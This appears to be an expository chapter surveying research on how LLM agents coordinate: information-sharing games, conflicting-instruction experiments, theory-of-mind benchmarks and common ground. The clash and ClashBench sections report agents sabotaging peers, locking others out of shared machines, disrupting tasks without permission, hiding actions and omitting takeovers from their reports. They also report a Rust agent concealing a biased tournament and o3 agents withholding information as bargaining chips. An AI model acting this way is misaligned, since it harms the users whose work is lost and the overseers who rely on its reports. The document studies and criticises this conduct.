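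Messages mattered far more in ALEM than in CooperBench. Without them, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5 to 5.3, while its score for ordinary progress fell only from 13.8 to 11.6. The two results are consistent because ALEM's agents need to agree on a target, who should act and in which step, which fits in a short message. This is close to the spatial coordination that messages also improved in CooperBench. Making sure that two pieces of code use the same definition of a total is harder to do in a sentence, and ALEM does not test it.

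Mixing models did not help either. Tessera and colleagues tested six teams of different models and compared each with the average its members achieved among copies of themselves. Every mixed team coordinated worse, by 3.3 points on average, although most made slightly more ordinary progress. Roles also mattered in the team made up only of Gemma and Gemini models, which scored 5.0 on coordination with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6 after the three agents swapped roles and Gemini became the miner. Six teams is a small sample, but a model's score with copies of itself probably overstates how well it will coordinate with a different model.

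## Willingness to help and the handling of conflicting instructions

When a CooperBench pair fails, the score doesn't show whether one agent was unwilling to help the other or tried to help and did it badly. Either could explain an unanswered question. Willingness is easiest to see when helping is so simple and takes so little effort that a failure to help has few other explanations. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built a game of that kind.

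### A game in which helping is free

Ten agents, all running on the same model, play the staff of one company for 20 rounds. The company's work depends on 100 pieces of information, such as last quarter's sales figures, and each agent starts with a different set. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four particular pieces. An agent that holds all four can submit the task, which earns $10,000, and then receives a new one. A public directory lists who holds which piece. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send them and submit tasks as often as it likes. Messages are free, and an agent that sends a piece keeps a copy. It can also send a false value, which halves what the recipient earns from the task at no cost to the sender.

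The prompt tells every agent to maximise the whole system's revenue and to cooperate with the others. A scoreboard also shows each agent's own earnings and credits a task only to the agent that submits it. Sending a piece therefore leaves the sender's total unchanged, so a purely selfish agent would have no reason to send or to refuse. An agent that gives the instruction any weight should send.

The best policy is to ask every holder for every missing piece, answer every request truthfully and submit as soon as possible. An agent that asks in one round has its pieces by the end of that round and submits in the next, so each task takes two rounds:

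$$10 \text{ agents} \times 2 \text{ tasks} \times \frac{20 \text{ rounds}}{2} = 200 \text{ tasks}$$

A script that follows this policy averaged 204, slightly more because agents accumulate pieces that later tasks need. Yadav and colleagues use 204 as the ceiling.

They ran each of eight models five times. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 161 tasks, or 79% of the ceiling. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50%, and the more capable o3 only 17%. Yadav and colleagues also compared the scores with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and found a correlation of just 0.16. With only eight models, that figure is compatible with anything from a strong negative relationship to a strong positive one. The study shows that a capable model can cooperate badly, but not that more capable models tend to cooperate less, though its title might suggest that.

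### Automating one side of the exchange

To complete a task in this game, an agent has to ask for pieces, other agents have to send them, and the first agent has to submit the result. A low total could come from any of these steps. Yadav and colleagues therefore ran the game in two further versions:

1. Software makes the requests. Every round, it asks the listed holders for every piece that each agent lacks. The agents decide only whether to answer and when to submit.
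2. Software sends the replies. It answers every request truthfully. The agents decide only what to ask for and when to submit.

If a model does well in the second version but badly in the ordinary game, it can evidently ask and submit, so its replies are probably the problem. A model that does well in the first version answers readily and probably needs help with asking. The scores below are percentages of the ceiling.

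| Model | Ordinary game | Software makes the requests | Software sends the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

The method can separate how well a model asks for information from how readily it shares it. Gemini 2.5 Flash shares readily but asks poorly, and neither is visible from its ordinary score of 31%. o3 asks well but does not share readily. It plays almost perfectly when software answers for its teammates, but perfect requests do not improve its score.

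### Did the models withhold?

Yadav and colleagues conclude in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini actively withhold information. In the lay summary, they write that many models "refused" to help.

The evidence is fairly good for o3. The prompt asks each agent to write down private thoughts along with its actions, and Yadav and colleagues searched these notes for phrases about withholding, bargaining or putting oneself first. They found such phrases in 39% of o3's notes, 8% of GPT-5-mini's, and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

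Even so, some of o3's reluctance may come from a misunderstanding. Another o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need". Senders in this game always keep what they send, but the printed prompt doesn't include this rule, and it calls sending a "transfer". An agent could work out the rule by noticing that its list of pieces doesn't shrink after it sends one. An agent that hadn't noticed this would think that helping others meant giving up its pieces.

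The case against o3-mini is much weaker. Software that asks perfectly should raise a model's score or at worst leave it unchanged, but o3-mini's fell from 50% to 17%. A fixed unwillingness to share can't explain the drop, because o3-mini's agents share often in the ordinary game. Each finishes about ten tasks, which takes roughly 30 pieces it didn't start with, so around 300 pieces change hands in a typical run.

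Something about the automated version must have made o3-mini play worse, most likely the volume of requests. Messages per run rose from about 450 to about 800 while output fell by two-thirds, so messages per completed task rose from 4.4 to 23.3. The share of requests that agents answered dropped from 95% to 77%, and the share of ready tasks that they submitted dropped from 95% to 61%. An agent that forgets to submit its own finished task isn't withholding anything from other agents. It looks more like an agent that has lost track of its work because of the many requests, which the software renews every round.

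Automating the requests may also have removed something useful, since agents that write their own often offer something in return, such as a piece the other agent needs. If o3-mini responds better to an offer than to a bare demand, its sharing is partly conditional, which would be some evidence for Yadav and colleagues' view. Running the game with the same automated wording but fewer requests per round would help tell the two explanations apart.

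o3-mini's notes don't suggest a refusal either. Only 0.1% of them contain withholding language. They come from runs that averaged 27 tasks, not the 103 of the ordinary game, so they can't explain how the model behaved when it did well. But they do show that it could do badly while writing almost nothing about holding back.

The response and submission percentages are questionable. Yadav and colleagues report o3-mini's response rate in the ordinary game as 94.6% in one place and 70.5% in another. Their submission rate also can't be exactly what they describe. Ten agents with two tasks each can have at most 20 finished tasks waiting, yet o3's figures imply about 43. Perhaps the measure counts a waiting task again each round. The drop in o3-mini's total is far too large for these problems to matter, but they make it hard to say how much of the drop came from replies and how much from submissions.

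The experiment shows which step of the exchange goes wrong, but not why. The reason probably differs between o3 and o3-mini.

### Three remedies

Yadav and colleagues tried three changes to the game. In the first, they kept the general goal in the prompt and added explicit steps: request everything you need, send what others request, and submit as soon as you can. In the second, the sender earned $1,000 per piece, a tenth of the value of a task. In the third, they hid from each agent the other agents' revenue, public system notices, and the record of its earlier thoughts. The table gives the average number of tasks per run.

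| Model | No remedy | Explicit steps | Bonus for sending | Revenue hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

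The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, as one would expect of a model that can play well but has no incentive to send. Yadav and colleagues conclude from such results that bonuses help unwilling models and explicit steps help inept ones. But o3 is the only model that gained more from the bonus than from the steps. GPT-5-mini, which they class as unwilling, doubled its output when the prompt spelled out what to do. Some of what looks like unwillingness may be a failure to work out what "cooperate" requires on each turn.

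Hiding revenue helped o3-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, though GPT-4.1-mini still finished only 25 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell, but its results varied so much between runs that the fall may be due to chance. Because this remedy removed three things at once, the results can't establish that comparison with rivals caused the harm.

Explicit steps are more useful in practice because they helped every model to some degree and have no obvious side effect. The reward per piece encouraged some agents to send information nobody had asked for. This was harmless in a game that ignores duplicates, but rewarding messages in a real team would increase the number sent. For the checkout pair, explicit steps would mean a rule that each agent reports any change to the total function and answers its partner's questions before continuing its own work.

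All eight models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The decomposition will be just as useful on newer models, as long as the automated requests arrive at a rate the agents can handle.

### When instructions clash

The agents in the information game all had the same goal. If different agents receive conflicting instructions, an agent that works hard for its own user works against the others.

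Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set up such a clash in August 2026 for *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Researchers told three copies of one Claude model to rewrite the same Python backend (the part of a service that runs on a server). One agent had to move it to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. Each agent had its own machine but did the work on a fourth that all three could control, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes per model and watched each episode for four hours.

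Nobody had told the agents to compete, but each soon found that something kept undoing its work and wrongly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. All the models then escalated. Agents sabotaged one another's versions, locked one another out of the shared machine and disguised what they were doing.

Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds: force, where one agent locked out the rest; passivity, where all but one agent gave up; a truce that every agent accepted; and runs that never settled. Mythos 5, the most capable model in the test, reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the two oldest models, either ended by force or never settled.

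The agents had no chat channel, so they negotiated through files and commit messages. In a typical truce, they apologised, removed their hostile programs, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent admitted that its peers had acted with integrity and it had not.

### Why skill did not always bring earlier peace

Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled the conflict within two hours, while the two older models left dozens of runs unresolved. But in some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. Anthropic counts these runs as truces, so the 98% figure for Mythos 5 covers only how its runs ended and doesn't measure how much damage came first.

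Part of the reason is that one agent can use force alone, whereas a truce needs all three. Suppose each agent has a 20% chance of locking the others out before anyone proposes terms. If the agents decide independently, a lockout happens in 49% of runs, since

$$1 - 0.8^3 \approx 0.49$$

Copies of one model tend to act alike, so the true figure would be lower, but a mostly peaceful model can still produce many violent openings.

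Skill also makes force faster and more likely to work. One Mythos Preview agent considered cutting off the others' access, noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", and weighed that against an endless conflict that would leave the service unusable. A weaker agent has less reason to find this argument tempting, because its lockout might fail. To stop in time, an agent needs to suspect early on that its rivals are also following orders and be willing to pause its own task when it does, and skill at migrating code provides neither.

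Anthropic's results support a weaker claim than its inference that a disposition to get along with others is independent of other abilities. The most capable model almost always ended in a truce, so the two are not fully independent, but more skill didn't guarantee restraint along the way.

The experiment also can't show how often such conflicts happen. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, points out that the researchers created the contradiction themselves and gave every agent full control of the shared machine. The experiment included only Claude models.

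Evidence on other companies' models comes from *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 models from six families on 268 cases in which an agent needs something that a running task already uses. In one case, the agent has to train a model on a graphics processor that is busy serving another model. In another, it has to book a room where a team has a regular meeting. The agent can disrupt the existing task but doesn't have permission to. The benchmark includes only cases in which the new task worked when the resource was free and ran into trouble when it wasn't.

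In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its own task and the existing task failed. Agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs and deliberately interfered in 68.5% of those. When agents reported the conflict, they stopped to let the user decide in only 19.4% of runs. A sentence in the prompt asking agents to avoid affecting existing work reduced successful takeovers by only about 6 percentage points. After roughly a third of the takeovers, the final report mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it.

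Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest takeover rate, at 25%. These cases are a stress test, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary use. But the existing task never retaliated, so nothing provoked the agents. Agents that push other work aside without provocation would probably start fights like those in Anthropic's experiment.

### A truce at the users' expense

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the matter with a tournament. They built the backend in each language, measured how fast each version ran, and agreed that the winner would take over. The Rust agent's private reasoning shows that it expected Rust to win and took care not to appear to be choosing measures that favored Rust. Rust won, and the other two agents politely conceded and abandoned the migrations their users had asked for.

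The three agents coordinated well. They agreed openly on a procedure, and the losers accepted the result although it meant giving up their tasks. This would meet Gilbert's requirement that no one withdraw from a joint commitment unilaterally, and it stopped the damage. According to the commentary, the truce succeeded but the delegation failed, because two of the three users lost what they had asked for.

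That verdict seems right. If two lawyers settled their clients' dispute by tossing a fair coin, the clients would still have a complaint, because the lawyers had gambled with something that wasn't theirs. The Go user may have chosen Go because the company's engineers know it, which no speed test would reveal. The Rust agent's concealed advantage makes things worse, but an honest tournament would have had the same basic fault.

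The agents had good reason to stop fighting, since no outcome could satisfy all three instructions and hours of sabotage served nobody, but this didn't justify choosing a winner. They had shown that they could build and measure all three versions, so they could have left the Python backend running, given the users every version with its measurements, and let them choose. The truces in which agents stood down and asked for a human came closer to this. In the terms of Levesque and colleagues, an agent that finds its goal impossible has a duty to make that known, and the user who set the goal has the strongest claim to be told.

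Sometimes agents can properly settle a conflict themselves. In a demonstration of *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for agents that act for different people, one Claude agent wanted to fix a security bug in a web application and another wanted to reorganise overlapping code. When asked in separate model calls how to handle the overlap, both agents said the security fix should go first. The protocol provides a structured channel for such exchanges, so people can check afterwards who agreed to what. This is a single, favourable example, which worked because the two jobs were compatible and only their order was in doubt.

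The checkout pair is in the same position. Discount codes and euro payments can both go into the program, and the agents can decide which change comes first without asking permission. No ordering would resolve the conflict in the migration, because whichever agent went last would replace the work of the other two.

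## Modelling the other agent

Once the two checkout agents have settled whose change goes first, each still has to work out what the other needs from it. The discount agent's model of the currency agent has to cover four things:

- what it can see, which is its own copy of the program and the messages it receives, but not the discount agent's files;
- what it knows, which may include the exchange rates but not the fact that every discount code is in pounds;
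- what it wants, which is a checkout that accepts euros;
- what it will do next, which may be to change what the total function returns.

An agent can get one of these right and another wrong. If the currency agent reads the pricing rules in the morning and somebody changes them at noon, the agent can still see the file but has an outdated idea of its contents. An agent may also know its partner's plan and ignore it, as in CooperBench's failures of expectation.

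### Orders of belief

The partner may be modelling the agent too. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) classifies agents by how many levels of this modelling they use. An order-0 agent treats its partner as part of the environment. An order-1 agent assumes that its partner is order 0, predicts what it will do and picks the best reply. An order-2 agent assumes that its partner is order 1, so it expects the partner to predict its actions.

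Modelling a partner more deeply does not always improve coordination. If the total function needs a new test, two order-0 agents will both write one. Two order-1 agents will each predict that the other will write it, so neither will. If one agent is order-0 and the other is order-1, only the order-0 agent will write it. The paper therefore recommends working out how the partner reasons and adapting to that.

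*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses an operator *K* to write such nested knowledge. Let *f* be the fact that the total function now returns an amount plus a currency, and let *c* and *d* be the currency agent and the discount agent.

- $K_d(f)$: the discount agent knows the fact, so it can write code that fits.
- $K_c(K_d(f))$: the currency agent knows that the discount agent knows, so it can stop explaining and build on it.
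- $K_d(K_c(K_d(f)))$: the discount agent knows that its partner knows this, so it need not confirm again.

Continued without end, the series becomes common knowledge. Juneja and colleagues stop at three levels because people find deeper ones difficult too.

### A tailor, a surgeon and four words

In a game from *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), two players must pick the same word from a list without talking. One plays a tailor and the other a surgeon, and the words are *bicycle*, *scalpel*, *fabric* and *stitches*.

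The players need a Schelling point, a choice that stands out to both of them without discussion. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win if they match. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs of answers win, but people often converge on 1, 50 or 100.

If both players know both professions, *stitches* stands out, because it belongs to both trades. Now suppose that only the tailor knows who the partner is. The surgeon knows nothing about the tailor, except that the tailor knows the surgeon's profession. The tailor can reason as follows:

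1. The word closest to my own work is *fabric*. The surgeon doesn't know that I am a tailor and has no reason to choose it.
2. *Stitches* links our two trades, but only I know what the two trades are. To the surgeon, it is just another surgical word, and a less typical one than *scalpel*.
3. The surgeon knows that I know about the surgery, and can expect me to choose a surgical word.
4. So I should choose *scalpel*.

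The tailor has to set aside two facts that are true, relevant and in its own context. This is awkward for a language model because it writes its answer from everything in its context, which may not show which parts its partner also has.

If neither player knows the other's profession, both have to ignore their own. Rocca and colleagues treat *bicycle* as the right answer in that case, because it favours neither profession.

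### What false-belief stories leave out

Psychologists usually test theory of mind with a story. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who says Sally will look in the basket has distinguished Sally's belief from the truth. Language models do well on stories like this, but there are three reasons not to conclude much from that.

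Models have very probably seen the story and many variants of it in training, so they may recognise the pattern without tracking anyone's beliefs. The wording can also reveal the answer. *SimpleToM* (2024) notes that many test stories state that a character "notices" or "does not notice" something, so a model can answer by matching keywords. Its own stories leave such words out, so a reader has to infer, for example, that a shopper can't see into an opaque can of crisps.

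The third reason, which matters most for joint action, is that a model answering a question about Sally never has to act on the answer. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict others' behaviour *literal* theory of mind, and the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them *functional* theory of mind. People who have one normally have the other. To test whether this is also true of language models, Riemer and colleagues had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time.

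Players gained one point for a win and lost one for a loss. Llama 2 70B predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time, but earned 0.97 points per round less than it would have by always playing the winning move. Random play falls short by 1.00, so the model made almost no use of its predictions. A simple program that learned from past rounds fell short by only 0.08.

These models date from 2023, but small models still show the gap. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on the SimpleToM stories. It recognised what characters knew 99.4% of the time, but correctly predicted what they would do only 28.9% of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would have scored 50%. The lower score means the model was making a consistent mistake, most likely predicting that characters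 would act on information only the reader had.

Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its score on predicting behaviour to 63.2%. Much of the failure therefore came from not using a belief the model could already report. Even with the reminder, it got more than a third of the predictions wrong. Saxena and colleagues tested only three open models, the largest with 20 billion parameters.

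### Choosing a word the partner will choose

The word game requires an LLM to act on its model of its partner. Rocca and colleagues tested 14 LLMs, from small open ones to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and paired each with a copy of itself. Each pair played 90 games, covering every combination of ten word lists, three levels of knowledge and three prompts. The first prompt asked only for a word, the second for step-by-step reasoning, and the third for reasoning about what the other player knows and will do. The table gives the share of games in which both players chose the expected word.

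| Who knows the other's profession | Expected word | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Most other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | *stitches* | Nearly 100% | Under 50% |
| Only the tailor | *scalpel* | Nearly 100% | About 20–30% |
| Neither | *bicycle* | Poor without the prompt about the other player | 10–30% with that prompt, almost none otherwise |

When only one player knew the other's profession, that player usually caused the failure by choosing its own word or the shared one. When neither knew, players mostly chose their own word, often after wrongly assuming their partner knew their profession. Many other games failed even though the written reasoning correctly tracked what both players knew, much as some models could predict that an opponent would play *rock* but didn't play *paper*.

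The gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other models is less secure than it looks. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the word lists, so the right answers depended on which words stand out to it, and it was the only model of its size in the test. Each figure for a given model, condition and prompt comes from ten games, and two of the ten lists include a tailor and a surgeon. Rocca and colleagues did not test people.

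I would also question *bicycle* as the only sensible choice when neither player knows the other. 

A player who ignores the professions can see that *stitches* goes with both *fabric* and *scalpel*, so it stands out too. If both players choose it, they have coordinated, but the scoring counts their match as accidental.

### Working out who knows what

The prompts in the word game state exactly who knows what. On a real job, an agent has to infer this from what its partner says. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2025) tested this inference with recordings of human pairs. A searcher walked through a building looking for boxes, while a director with an incomplete map gave instructions by voice. Three models read the transcripts of six conversations, 1,142 utterances in all. After each utterance, they noted both people's beliefs, goals and commitments, including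 what each thought the other believed. Two people did the same from the dialogue alone. The study compared all these notes with a set that people had made with the help of video from the searcher's head camera.

The models often added beliefs that nothing in the record supported. Across the six conversations, Claude Sonnet 4 added 1,510 such beliefs, o3-mini added 645 and Gemma added 446, while the people added 233. The models' errors clustered where speakers referred to places or stumbled over their words.

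The totals for all kinds of error are less useful because each model judged its own notes, while Claude judged the people's. By these totals, the people made more errors than o3-mini or Gemma. However, when Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked one conversation by hand, only 52% of the errors Claude had found in the people's notes were real. Correcting for this would widen the gap in unsupported beliefs, unless the judges also missed many errors in the people's notes.

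An agent that wrongly assumes its partner knows something will leave out the message the partner needs. Juneja and colleagues' benchmark, EnactToM, shows the consequences in household tasks that two to four agents do in a simulated home. Each agent has private facts, cannot enter some rooms and can send only a few messages. To make sure that each task tested how agents handle knowledge, Juneja and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could complete when all of them had all the facts. After each run, they also asked the agents what their partners believed.

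On the hard half of the benchmark, the seven models answered an average of 45% of the belief questions correctly on a single attempt, but completed an average of 5% of the tasks. No model completed the same task in all three attempts.

But the gap disappears on the standard half, where the models completed about 19% of tasks and answered about 19% of belief questions correctly. Both Gemini models did better on the tasks than on the questions. The halves probably differ partly because a coding agent wrote the hard tasks from examples, 90% of which current models had failed to complete, so the hard half favours tasks that models fail to carry out. The gap there is not good evidence that models generally understand their partners better than they act on that understanding.

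Juneja and colleagues read 40 failures and traced 37 to how the agents handled knowledge. In one, an agent knew which cabinet the team needed, but told its partners only after they had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong cabinet. In another, an agent kept asking its partner to act in a room that the partner couldn't enter.

### Observing, sharing and predicting

If agents have trouble inferring their partner's state, software could simply supply it. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, tested what this achieves. Two agents running on the same model, one as a simulated human and the other as a robot, do household jobs such as moving plates to the kitchen. They cannot send messages, and each normally knows only about the objects it has seen itself. Szlatincsán and colleagues switched three additions on and off:

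- **Observe.** While the agents are in the same room, each sees what the other is doing, such as picking up an apple, and what is in the other's view.
- **Share.** While they are in the same room, they pool all they know about where objects are and what state they are in. Nothing records which agent supplied a fact.
- **Predict.** Before each decision, an agent names its partner's next action and then chooses its own.

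They ran all eight combinations with four models on 1,000 tasks. Each cell below gives the percentage of tasks completed without prediction, then with it.

| Addition | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9 → 55.0 | 76.0 → 72.9 | 80.4 → 76.0 | 82.3 → 75.2 |
| Share | 54.3 → 56.2 | 76.9 → 72.1 | 79.9 → 75.8 | 82.2 → 75.6 |
| Observe | 58.8 → 56.6 | 76.2 → 72.5 | 81.2 → 79.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 |
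| Both | 62.3 → 57.2 | 77.5 → 72.8 | 81.1 → 78.6 | 82.4 → 80.0 |

Observing and sharing hardly changed how many tasks the agents completed, but they saved work. Observing cut unnecessary rearrangements from 38.2% of DeepSeek's actions to 28.1%, and sharing shortened Gemini's runs by 25%. The weakest model did worse with sharing alone, perhaps because its records showed objects in new places without showing that its partner had moved them.

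Prediction lowered success in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 points. Any one of the smaller drops could be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain so many.

The predictions were mostly wrong. Lenient scoring gave an agent credit for naming what its partner was already doing. When only the partner's next action counted, the best model named the right type of action about a third of the time. Even two models with complete knowledge of the house predicted wrongly more than half the time, and making predictions still lowered their success. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that agents acted on their guesses and skipped jobs they expected the partner to do.

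The set-up may have added to the harm. The version with prediction had a longer prompt because it also described the partner's tools. An agent had at most 250 output tokens per decision, so writing a prediction left fewer tokens for reasoning about its own action.

The experiment shows that requiring an agent to guess its partner's next action does harm when the guesses are poor, but a good partner model could still be useful. When observing and sharing raised the accuracy of the DeepSeek robot's predictions from 28% to 49% on the lenient scoring, the harm from requiring predictions fell from 7.1 points to 2.4. The other models followed this pattern loosely or not at all. Saxena and colleagues' reminder, by contrast, gave the model a correct belief and helped a great deal.

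### Partner model or reaction?

Szlatincsán and colleagues conclude that their agents coordinated mainly by reacting to what they could see. If they are right, good teamwork is not evidence that agents model their partners. Copies of the same model can also coordinate by reasoning alike, which is easier than modelling each other.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city or a colour. Some only had to give a valid answer, some had to match another player, and some had to differ from another player. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

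| Players | Any valid answer | Told to match | Told to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of a model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Copies of the same model agreed 58% of the time when they had no reason to, and trying to match raised this by only 14 points. Gemma 3 27B agreed with its copy 92% of the time when it was free to say anything, 92% when it had to match and 93% when it had to differ. Judged on the matching task alone, it would look like the best coordinator of the 16 models. When Ballestero and colleagues told models whether they faced a copy of themselves or a person, the models wrote different things about the other player, but their success hardly changed.

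Aharon and colleagues found that longer reasoning did not improve matching on multiple-choice questions. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option, although the options were listed in random order.

Other evidence suggests that agents do more than think alike. In the word game, Gemini 3.1 Pro switched from *stitches* to *scalpel* when the players' knowledge changed, even though the words and professions stayed the same. Thinking alike cannot explain this on its own, because something has to make both copies switch. Training can also improve partner models. *ToM2Vec* (2026) describes a method that trains an agent to predict a numerical summary of its partner's private reasoning. The benefit carried over to partners the agent had not trained with, including a stronger commercial model, which is hard to explain if the agent was merely thinking like its training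 partner.

Riemer and colleagues think that the distinction matters little in practice, because an agent can respond perfectly to a partner without representing the partner's mind. An agent can do this against an opponent that always plays *rock*, since it can learn what works from a hundred rounds. Their point is less helpful when two agents meet once on an unfamiliar program, because each agent has no history to learn from and must rely mostly on what it can find out about its partner's knowledge.

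To show whether an agent is modelling its partner or only reacting, an experiment has to change what the partner knows and keep everything else the same. The checkout could provide such an experiment. A shared note describes what the total function returns, and somebody corrects it at step 12. The currency agent sees a log of when its partner opened each file. It can send one message, containing either the correction or a rounding rule that its partner has never seen but needs less urgently.

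In one version, the log shows that the discount agent read the note at step 10, so it has the old description and needs the correction. In the other, it read the note at step 14 and needs the rounding rule. The note, the program and the partner's latest action are identical in both. An agent that only reacts to the current state of the work will send the same message in both versions, while one that tracks its partner's knowledge will change its message.

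The partner should follow a script, so that the agent can't succeed just because the two think alike. The log should give only the step numbers, because a line such as "has not seen the correction" would let the agent use the keyword shortcut again. A control version should move some irrelevant event, such as a test run, to check that the agent doesn't switch messages whenever the log changes. Asking the agent separately what its partner believes would show whether a failure came from a wrong belief or from not using a correct one. The word game comes closest to this design, but its prompts state the players' knowledge outright and it pairs copies of one model.

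An agent might pass by learning to compare two step numbers. If it passes only with files and step numbers, it has learned a rule about logs. On the behavioural reading, it has a partner model, whatever goes on inside it, if it also passes when the partner learns things from messages, from meetings or by watching a test fail.

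## Building a shared picture of the task

Suppose the currency agent works out that its partner has the old description of the total function, and sends the correction. It has modeled its partner correctly, but the two agents may still not share a picture of the task. The discount agent might run out of steps before it reads the message, or it might read the message and take "amount" to mean the price before the discount. Even if the discount agent understands the message, the currency agent can't tell that it has.

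### How a message becomes common ground

Common ground is what the parties to a conversation take each other to have understood and accepted. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that a speaker can't add to it alone. In a conversation they quote, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, and stumbles just before the last word. Barbara replies "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and she answers "no" only after that. In their view, when Barbara first replied, Alan had uttered a question but had not yet asked it, because asking a question requires the listener to understand it.

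A contribution to a conversation has two phases. The speaker presents something, expecting a sign that the listener has understood it, and the listener accepts it by giving that sign. The sign only needs to be strong enough for both to believe that the listener has understood well enough for their purpose. Someone taking down a book's identification number will repeat it back, which would be odd in casual gossip.

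When a speaker finishes, the listener may have failed to notice the message, noticed it without hearing it properly, heard it without understanding it, or understood it. Barbara apparently heard the end of Alan's question but wasn't sure what he meant. Her "have a car?" started a repair, which clears up the trouble before the conversation moves on.

People look for positive evidence that they have been understood and do not treat silence as proof. Clark and Brennan describe the most common forms of this evidence, which are an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", continued attention, and a next turn that fits. A fitting next turn also prevents an endless exchange of confirmations. When Barbara answers "no", her answer shows that she has understood the question and is also the next contribution, so nobody has to confirm the confirmation separately.

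LLM agents have less of this evidence. An agent that communicates only by text can't see its partner look puzzled, and an acknowledgement is weak evidence because a model will readily write "got it" whether or not it has understood. The partner's next turn is better evidence. If the discount agent replies that it will convert the five pounds into euros before subtracting, it shows how it interpreted the message, and the currency agent can correct any mistake. In CooperBench's Jinja failure, one agent gave its partner this kind of evidence by reporting the opposite default from the one they had discussed, but neither agent noticed, so they never began to repair the misunderstanding.

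### Why no number of acknowledgements is enough

Common knowledge is stricter than common ground because it requires an endless series of "everyone knows that everyone knows". *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) treats each step in the series as a separate level of knowledge.

The levels can make a practical difference. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know, and then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. The first time, both say no. Alice can now reason that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both say yes the second time.

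The father's announcement helped because each child now knew that the other knew. If he had told each child privately, neither could have worked it out. Similarly, two agents who are sent the same fact separately know less than they would if the operator also told each that the other has it. Halpern and Moses show that the levels of knowledge merge if all the agents base their knowledge on one common memory, which is part of the appeal of shared notes.

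Agents that can coordinate only through messages face the coordinated attack problem. Two generals will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes attacking at dawn. A won't attack without knowing that the proposal arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. But B won't attack without knowing that the acknowledgement arrived, so A must acknowledge that, and so on. Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge about what the other general knows.

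The proof that no finite exchange is enough works backwards from the last message:

1. Suppose that some procedure guarantees that the generals attack together or not at all, and that they attack after a certain number of delivered messages.
2. The general who sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived.
3. Since they always attack together, the other general must attack even if it doesn't arrive.
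4. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and the generals could do without it.
5. The same argument removes the message before it, and eventually all of them. But with no messages at all, B has never heard of the plan.

The result holds even when every message gets through, because a message could have been lost. Morris and Shin (1996) conclude in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* that common knowledge is necessary for perfect coordination.

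Software rarely loses a message between two LLM agents, but the recipient may still finish its work before reading the message, lose it when software shortens a long context, or misunderstand it. To the sender, each of these failures looks the same as a message that never arrived.

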